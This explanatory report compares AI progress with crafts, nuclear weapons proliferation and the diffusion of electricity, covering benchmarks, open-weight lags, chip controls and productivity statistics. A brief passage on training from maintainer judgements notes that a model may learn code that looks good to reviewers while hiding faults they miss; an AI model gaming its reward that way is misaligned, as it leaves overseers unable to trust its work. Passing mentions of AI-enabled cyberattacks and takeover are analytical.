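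A model that could only approach the best human work would not have produced these results. But Alpöge's guidance makes the Riemann proof a joint achievement, and successes attract far more attention than failed attempts, so the three results show the models' best work rather than their usual work. Mathematicians also value more than correctness. The computer accepted the 17-million-line proof despite its length, but nobody could read all of it. A 76,000-line version followed within five days.

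In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti offer an explanation for why mathematics came first. They wrote that AI had not yet produced any major breakthroughs in research. That claim is now out of date, but they had already noted mathematics as an apparent exception, partly because mathematicians write down more of what they know than most scientists do. In other fields, researchers pass on much of their know-how in laboratories or over lunch, and published articles almost never describe what failed. A model trained on those articles is like an apprentice potter who has seen only finished pots and none that cracked in the kiln.

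Trial-and-error training fills part of that gap in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses few resources. A failed chemistry experiment uses up materials and perhaps a week of laboratory time, and the chemist may not know afterwards what went wrong.

### Work that people have to judge

Software contains both kinds of task. A computer can test whether a program runs, but the person who maintains a project may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit with the rest. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the coding company Cognition introduced a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

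A model family that helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture gets only about half marks for writing code that a maintainer would accept. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm". METR and Epoch AI also found that models showed weak judgement in their own tests.

None of this proves that judgement stops improving at human level. One score shows how far one model has got, and a forecaster would need scores from several generations of models to see whether progress was slowing. Knowing how skilled programmers score on the same tasks would also help, because good programmers have changes rejected too, and a human master might fall well short of 100%.

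Developers can also use maintainers' judgement to train a language model. They can collect maintainers' decisions, train a second model to predict them, and reward the language model for code that the second model predicts maintainers would accept. The language model's skill is then limited by what maintainers can recognise as good, which may be well above what they could write themselves, just as a potter can recognise a bowl better than any they have made. But the language model may learn to write code that looks good to maintainers and has faults they miss.

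The craft comparison may therefore still hold for judgement over the next few years. Human approval is slower and more expensive to collect than the result of an automatic check, and people can't reliably reward quality they can't see.

### What happens to skill after someone acquires it

Even where a model learns at a craftsman's pace, its skill can spread much faster. A master potter may spend years training each apprentice, who may never become as good. A developer can make equally skilled copies of a trained model almost at once, so a slow climb to expert level could end in a sudden increase in the supply of expert work, limited by the available chips. The copies also share the same weaknesses and may well make the same mistake where potters would make different ones, so a second copy's opinion is less useful than a second potter's.

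Copying also makes skill cheap. Cotton-Barratt calculated that in mid-2023 GPT-4 could write as much text as a person could type in an hour for about $0.60. Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, writes the same amount for $0.24, at its price of $40 per million tokens written. That figure excludes the text the model reads, any reasoning it writes before its answer, and the time a person spends checking the result, so an hour's worth of real work can cost much more.

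Developers can keep a trained model indefinitely and use its output to train the next one, so the highest level of skill reached is much less likely to fall than it is in a craft. Every generation of craftsmen starts again from nothing, which helps to keep the best work of one century close to the best work of the last. Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe how a laboratory also partly loses what it knows when a researcher leaves or a technician stops work. Developers can still lose their know-how about training in this way, because much of it belongs to people who can change employers.

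Craftsmen keep learning as they work, whereas using a language model doesn't normally change its parameters. A model may repeat a mistake that someone corrected days earlier, unless it has notes to consult or its developer retrains it. *EdgeBench* found that AI systems that carried over what they had learned did better than ones that spent the same total budget on repeated fresh attempts. If developers make this kind of learning reliable, models will gain one of the craftsman's main advantages, and many copies of a model could pool what they learn.

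The comparison is also misleading about range. A master craftsman is usually expert in one trade, but one language model can do expert work in many fields, so an improvement in training may affect lawyers, programmers and translators in the same month. The gains will be uneven, because some fields have more written examples than others and work that is easier to check.

Language models need far more examples than people do. Developers often train the largest models on several trillion tokens. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day about 17,000 years to read. An apprentice can learn to make a joint from a few demonstrations and some failed attempts. Language models are therefore likely to be weakest where little has been written down and nobody can check the results automatically, as in much traditional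 craft work.

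## How easily does the ability to build the technology spread?

Craft skill spreads slowly because an apprentice has to work beside someone who already has it. Anyone can read the basic physics of the atomic bomb in a textbook, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a bomb also depends heavily on unwritten know-how. They drew on the history of several bomb programmes and on designers' recollections. If they are right, the bomb and craft comparisons both predict that the ability to build a technology spreads more slowly than the written knowledge about it.

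### Why a stolen design wasn't enough

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, explains MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, so a spy can photograph it. Tacit knowledge is any other know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

The physicists who planned the American bomb expected trouble with the uranium and plutonium but thought the design would be simple. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, recount that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

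In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, set out to copy the design, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Even with this explicit knowledge, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb.

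Missing know-how doesn't account for all of that time. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and nobody can say how much sooner it would have had a bomb if the plutonium had come earlier. Britain had documents and several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its attempt to copy the design still took longer than the Manhattan Project, and the result differed significantly from the original. Iraq later bought much of its equipment and then needed time to learn to operate it. By its defeat in 1991, it had not worked out how to produce the material or design the weapon.

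MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter most for sophisticated weapons, but even a crude bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Dennis's partial list of other requirements, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes chemists, processing plants, electronics specialists, a test site and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

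Even well-informed forecasters overestimated how fast the bomb would spread. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, predicted that eight more countries might have it by 1973. Only China and, almost certainly, Israel had it by then. Several of the others, such as Sweden and Japan, could probably have built one but chose not to, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made it easier for them to stick to that choice. The number of nuclear states is therefore a poor measure of how hard the bomb is to build.

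### Can a country forget how to build it?

If tacit knowledge exists only in people, it can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if weapons designers died without training successors, the textbooks would survive, but a later government would have to repeat something like the original invention. They wrote that nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

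MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence partly from designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory. The designers modelled explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that using them still required human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at no more than a few dozen, and falling. The designers' jobs were at risk, which gave them a reason to say that nobody could replace them, so their testimony needs some support from other sources.

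Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989. The Government Accountability Office reported to Congress in 2009 that when the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers reconstructed the process, but the new material was not good enough. According to a Los Alamos account published the same year, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and modern purification removed it. The original workers couldn't have passed this on, because they had never known that the impurity mattered.

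The engineers eventually succeeded, after years rather than decades, which supports the word "qualified". The sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke added another qualification in 2012. They found that since the last American nuclear test in 1992, the laboratories had come to rely less on designers' experience of tests and more on computer simulation and smaller experiments. An institution that is trying to keep an ability can apparently replace some of the know-how it is losing, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were describing one that had stopped trying. Ritchie argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that making disarmament last means taking apart the whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions, as well as letting the skills fade.

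Language models would be much harder to uninvent. If every developer stopped training new ones, the people who know how would eventually retire, but the open-weight models already released would still run on any suitable computer. Projects such as OLMo have also published their data and code, so later engineers could repeat the whole process. The models might help, since they were trained on research papers and can write training code. They would be less help with the judgement that the weapons designers thought irreplaceable, which models also did badly on in Epoch AI's and METR's tests.

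### What a newcomer has to learn

Training a leading model also takes know-how, some of which Millidge (2026) tries to put into words in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*. Millidge argues that most attempts to scale up would fail, even though the scaling law makes progress look like a matter of buying more chips. They would fail because five things have to work at the same time. The training task must have no shortcuts. The data must be rich enough to keep teaching a larger model, and close to what the developer wants the model to do. The network's design must stay numerically stable as it grows, and so must the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Fifth, the developer needs hardware and software that can run all this on a very large scale. Researchers have done most of the work on the first four, so the last is now often the hardest.

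Some faults appear only in large models. In pretraining, a model has to predict each token without seeing it, but a small programming error can leak information about the text that comes next. A small model isn't capable enough to detect the leak, so its results look normal. A large model learns to exploit it, and the training run collapses for no obvious reason. Developers also can't afford to test many settings at full size, since each test would be an expensive training run, so they need ways to work out the right settings from smaller models.

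A developer without enough chips doesn't meet these problems and so never learns to deal with them. A limit on chips may therefore also limit know-how, much as a ban on nuclear tests deprives designers of experience. Millidge's account is limited as evidence because it comes from one practitioner, who calls much of it "vibes" and warns that some details may be wrong. Publishing the account also makes the know-how a little less tacit.

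Know-how about AI can spread in ways that bomb designers' know-how did not. A Los Alamos designer could hardly take a job with a competitor, but an AI researcher can move to a rival company and bring knowledge that is hard to write down. The British case suggests that a few experienced people don't help much if their new employer has no plutonium, but a rival AI company usually already has chips and engineers. Developers also publish many of their methods, which saves others from repeating failed experiments. And a follower can train its model on the answers of a leader's model, which passes on some of the skill without revealing how the leader produced it.

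Followers can also get by with far less computation. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations that went into three models and its index of their capabilities. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | Capability score | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
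| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | $29 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $690 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $8 million |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, scored far above GPT-4 with a little over a quarter of the computation. It also matched Grok 4 six months later with about one eighty-sixth of the computation, though Grok 4 is an extreme case and Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. GPT-5, which scored 150, used about eleven times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, by a similarly speculative estimate. Estimates of training costs also leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which may well cost more than the final run. Still, a company may need only tens of millions of dollars to catch up with a model that would have taken hundreds of millions to build first.

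### How far behind were the followers in late 2026?

The spread of language models is usually measured by how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, whose developer keeps the parameters private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a common scale and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

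Other measures mostly give longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used METR's data to compare how long a task open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its result in *The Epoch Brief* that October. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

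| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Common scale, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Capability index, average from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Tests with secret questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

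The difference between the last two rows suggests that the shorter figures understate how far behind open-weight models are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, but secret questions are harder to prepare for. Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the Soviet Union's four years.

The lag between closed and open-weight models used to be longer. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scored the open-weight Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on the same set of tests. No open-weight model closed that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

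Followers can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability if progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as followers' models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If AI research sped up enough to halve the doubling time, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

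Limiting access to a closed model delays others only briefly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its rivals, but Barry's figure for the lag in cybersecurity is similar. The defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

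Only a few developers can build models as strong as Moonshot's and Zhipu AI's, and people don't learn how by downloading one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Downloading such a model is like buying a pot without the glaze recipe, except that people can make as many copies of the model as they like.

Chinese developers have led in open-weight models despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese lead is weak evidence that the restrictions failed, because the strongest American developers keep their weights private, and the Chinese companies might have been even closer to the closed leaders with more chips.

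### What nuclear history can teach about control

Much of the literature comparing AI with the bomb is about how governments might control AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas. One group of works studies how scientists and governments handled a powerful new technology in its first years. Another covers rivalry between states, and a third covers international bodies and treaties. The most recent group covers safety rules within a country and borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

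Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. In one proposal, adapted from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, states would deter one another from seizing control of a far more capable AI by threatening to sabotage its infrastructure. Researchers also draw warnings from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Finally, because governments seriously discussed such a plan, equally ambitious proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

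The warning is the most useful of these uses to a forecaster. The Baruch Plan failed because of how governments treat a rival's advantage, and the same governments, or their successors, will decide what to do about AI. In Bartha's terms, the link between cause and outcome also holds for AI, whereas the link involving the bomb's explosive power did not. The other uses help people think of possibilities but don't show which are likely, and a precedent that makes bold proposals respectable does the same for bad ones.

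The review's method also favours its conclusion. Hatz included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so the sample was less likely to include people who thought the comparison useless. Hatz rightly suggests that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a valuable lesson, but most of that lesson comes from studying AI.

In a 2022 study covered by Hatz, Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety research until just before someone builds a very powerful system. He argues that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas out, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time to spend on safety. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests that a leader can lose the ideas without immediately losing the lead. But a lack of know-how delayed the Soviet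 Union for years, while the lag between language models is only months, so Ord's conclusion may fit AI better than it fits the bomb.

### Are chips like uranium?

Nuclear non-proliferation depends on controlling materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objected early to copying this system, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the case in more detail. It calls the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, but AI has no real equivalent, though advanced chips come closest.

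| | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is it essential? | Yes, even for a crude bomb | Leading models need a great many, and weaker ones need far fewer |
| Who makes it? | A limited number of large plants, mostly under state control | TSMC in Taiwan dominates production, using machines from the Dutch company ASML |
| Can inspectors find it? | It is radioactive, and plants can account for it by weight | It gives off no radiation, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers |
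| Does the amount needed fall? | Only so far, because physics sets a minimum | Yes, as training methods improve |
| Can inspectors tell civil from dangerous uses? | Often, since most power stations use uranium too weak for a bomb | Seldom, since the same chips serve both |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, the same chips can train one model after another |
| What does a thief of the finished product get? | One bomb | As many copies as the available computers can run |

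Chips are easier to control than uranium in only one respect, the number of suppliers. Many countries mine uranium, but only a few companies make the best chips. Those companies have kept their position even though competitors would earn enormous sums by matching them, which suggests that much of their skill is tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, if it applies to AI at all, probably applies most strongly to chipmaking. AI Frontiers predicts that the advantage will be temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up and export controls strengthen it.

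The falling amount of computation is a more serious problem for a treaty. Suppose that governments limit training runs to a tenth of the computation that a dangerous model would need, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold every year:

Years until the limit is too high = log(safety margin) / log(yearly reduction) = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

They would have to lower the limit within about two years and then keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring more ordinary work under the rules. A uranium treaty doesn't have this problem, because physics sets limits on a bomb's critical mass.

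Copying makes the spread of the technology even harder to control. Hatz notes that even researchers who favour controlling chips accept that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Controls can affect who trains the next model, but they can do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded. They would therefore have to focus on the strongest models before release, when a few companies hold them in a few large data centres. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz also reviews, thinks governments could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods in advance.

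### Does a general-purpose technology escape control?

AI Frontiers also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Its last objection is that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, while a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. This contrast is a little overdrawn, because the number of bombs and the ability to deliver them also mattered. In 1949, American officers did not expect a plan using most of their country's bombs to force a Soviet surrender. But the contrast still means that keeping a rival six months behind in AI achieves less than keeping a country from having any nuclear weapons.

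Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argues that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a nuclear bomb. The piece appeared in March, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel was responding to commentators who reasoned that no government would let a private company that had invented nuclear weapons dictate how to use them. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and governments banned or regulated particular ones without taking over every factory. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and leave the technology itself in many hands.

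A technology's usefulness in many fields doesn't necessarily make it impossible to control, because it can still depend on a few suppliers, as AI now depends on TSMC. But restricting it affects more people. A limit on chips, for example, also affects hospitals and car makers. Bans on particular uses work only if the authorities can find the offenders and survive the first offence. Governments decided that a ban on use was not enough for a weapon that could destroy a city, so they also controlled the material needed to build it.

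Hatz and AI Frontiers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatz defends nuclear history as a source of concepts and warnings, while AI Frontiers argues against copying nuclear institutions. AI Frontiers still thinks the comparison does harm, because it raises false hopes and takes time away from more practical rules, such as safety standards for particular industries. Neither measures that harm. AI Frontiers also accepts that export controls can buy time, and says the question is then how to use it, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities are an example of five months used well.

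Patel's argument depends on a forecast that many companies will be able to build advanced AI. Patel expects a wide range of developers to match the leading models of early 2026 within twelve months. The lags measured later that year are consistent with this for a handful of well-funded developers, but not for everyone. Patel's conclusion would change if a single organisation gained a lead that nobody could close and might use it to take over the world. In that case, Patel says, it would be unacceptable for the organisation to be a private company. A chain reaction in AI research could produce such a lead, and the published lags might not reveal it, because Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available ones and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

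## Will AI spread as slowly as steam and electricity did?

Only a few companies can build a leading language model, but most of AI's economic effect depends on the firms, hospitals and schools that will only use one. The comparison with steam and electricity applies to these users, who may need decades to reorganise around AI. Historians have documented this delay well for electricity. The economic figures for 2026 mostly fit a similar delay for AI, although programmers have taken up AI much faster than factories took up the electric motor.

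### Are language models a general-purpose technology?

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Electric motors, for example, let engineers design better factories.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, think AI has all three features (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Improvement is the easiest to show, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year.

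The evidence on AI's spread is more mixed. More than a billion people use AI, and a language model can help with almost any job that involves text or code. But Carollo and colleagues also find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

They cite coding assistants, search tools, new chips and faster scientific research as examples of invention in other industries. Their research examples include the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, an AI system (though not a language model) that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, technology companies made most of the new products. Hospitals or insurers that work in a new way because of AI would be the equivalent of redesigned factories, and those are still hard to find.

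### Forty years from the first motor to the surge

A technology can have all three features and still take a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830. It had its largest effect about a century after James Watt improved the steam engine in the 1760s.

Electricity spread faster than steam, but not by as much as its early users expected. The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers. In *Computer And Dynamo* (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity), David (1989) urged economists to allow enough time when looking for a new technology's effects. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

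At that time a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire building.

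At first, owners who bought a motor used it to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s, many owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so these savings came to less than 1% of total costs.

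The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. Many reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised such reports in 1901, so engineers knew what motors could do about twenty years before the gains appeared in national statistics.

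Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* lists the horsepower of American factory motors. The motors' share is that horsepower divided by Devine's totals for all factory machinery. The last column comes from Devine's index of output per hour worked.

| Year | Motors' share of the power driving factory machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
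| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1890s. Productivity growth began to surge only in the next decade, when many firms built new factories instead of putting motors into old ones. An economist looking at the figures in 1919 might have concluded that electricity did nothing for productivity.

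David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations brought the price down. During an investment boom in the 1920s, companies put up new buildings, and productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

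David and Wright attribute the productivity surge partly to the electric motor and partly to changes in the labor market. Before the First World War, more than a million Europeans moved to the United States each year. The war and then new laws ended this, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes had little to do with electricity but added to the surge because they happened at the same time. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on circumstances particular to American history, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of electricity. Some factories never caught up, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

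### How gains can hide in the statistics

Computers had a similar delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that the statistics themselves cause part of the puzzle. Economists usually estimate productivity growth by subtraction:

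Productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

- **Capital** means machines, buildings and anything else that a firm builds or buys once and uses for years.
- The **shares** are the parts of the firm's income that pay for capital and for labour.
- Whatever growth remains after the subtraction counts as a gain in efficiency.

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. This work is an investment, like a new machine, but official statistics miss much of it. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. The next year, those ten return to production, and the 100 workers make $11 million of goods because the new procedures are better.

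| | Before | Redesign year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| Redesign work, valued at its cost | none | $1 million | none |
| Productivity growth in official figures | | −10% | +22% |
| Productivity growth with the redesign counted | | 0% | +7% |

The official figures show a slump and then a boom. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, they would put the firm's output in the middle year at $10 million, as before. They would also count the redesign as capital in the final year. If a $1 million asset has to earn $0.3 million a year to pay for itself, only the other $0.7 million of extra output, or 7% of the original $10 million, is a gain in efficiency. The error in the official figures dips and then rises, which gives the J-curve its name.

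Nobody records most of this investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect procedures and skills that don't appear in its accounts. They estimate that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They found large effects for software and small but growing ones for AI, several years before ChatGPT.

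Share prices are a doubtful guide, because they also rise when investors are too optimistic. Weak productivity growth a few years after an invention fits two explanations equally well. Firms may be making investments that aren't measured, or the technology may not help them much, as the economist Robert Gordon argued about the technologies of the 2010s. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing figures for AI should be able to show that firms are spending time and money on reorganising, because otherwise every disappointing figure would seem to support the theory.

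### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions shape how a technology spreads, and that earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to how long it takes. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they regard electricity and the internet as normal too. In what they consider the median outcome, AI's transformative economic effects take decades.

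They separate steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, and other firms then decide whether to use those products and gradually change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in a laboratory doesn't cause an equally sudden change in offices.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was much simpler than a language model, but its failure gives hospitals good reason to test any new system slowly.

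Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, whereas the 2025 essay rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will.

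A rapid change in how ordinary organisations work and how much they produce would be evidence against their view, but an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be, because they already accept that AI is progressing rapidly.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They think people who point this out often fail to ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by running some tests on computers. How long AI takes to spread is therefore partly a political choice. A government could shorten the delay by reforming drug testing or lengthen it by banning AI from giving legal advice.

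### Users, costs and output in 2026

AI has gained users much faster than electricity did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI passed a billion users less than four years later. Electric motors took about 36 years after their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. But counting users or motors doesn't measure how much people's work has changed.

AI's effects on the whole economy are still small. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that American productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some signs of change among people early in their careers.

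The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than it usually does and much faster than in the overall economy. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause. David and Wright borrow a comparison between productivity gains that rise evenly across industries, like dough with yeast in it, and gains that come up here and there, like mushrooms. The gains of the 1920s were spread evenly, but AI's gains so far look more concentrated.

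Companies are more enthusiastic. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Executives who have just spent heavily on AI have a reason to praise it, so their statements are weaker evidence than output figures.

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is sometimes much steeper. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

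Cheaper electricity helped factories adopt motors, so cheaper AI should speed up adoption too. But most of the benefit from motors didn't come from cheap power. If a firm spends 1% of a project's budget on AI and the price falls 13-fold, it saves only 0.9% of the budget. The lower price probably matters more for work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, such as having a model check every contract in an archive.

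Software is the best place to look for fast change, because programmers took up AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. Few factories can have switched to electric motors that quickly. But developers who know their managers are counting changes can raise the number partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

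According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They found no matching rise in downloads.

The formula that limits how much AI can speed up research gives a rough idea of why. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast, everything else takes as long as before and releases rise 1.3-fold, then coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release:

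1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

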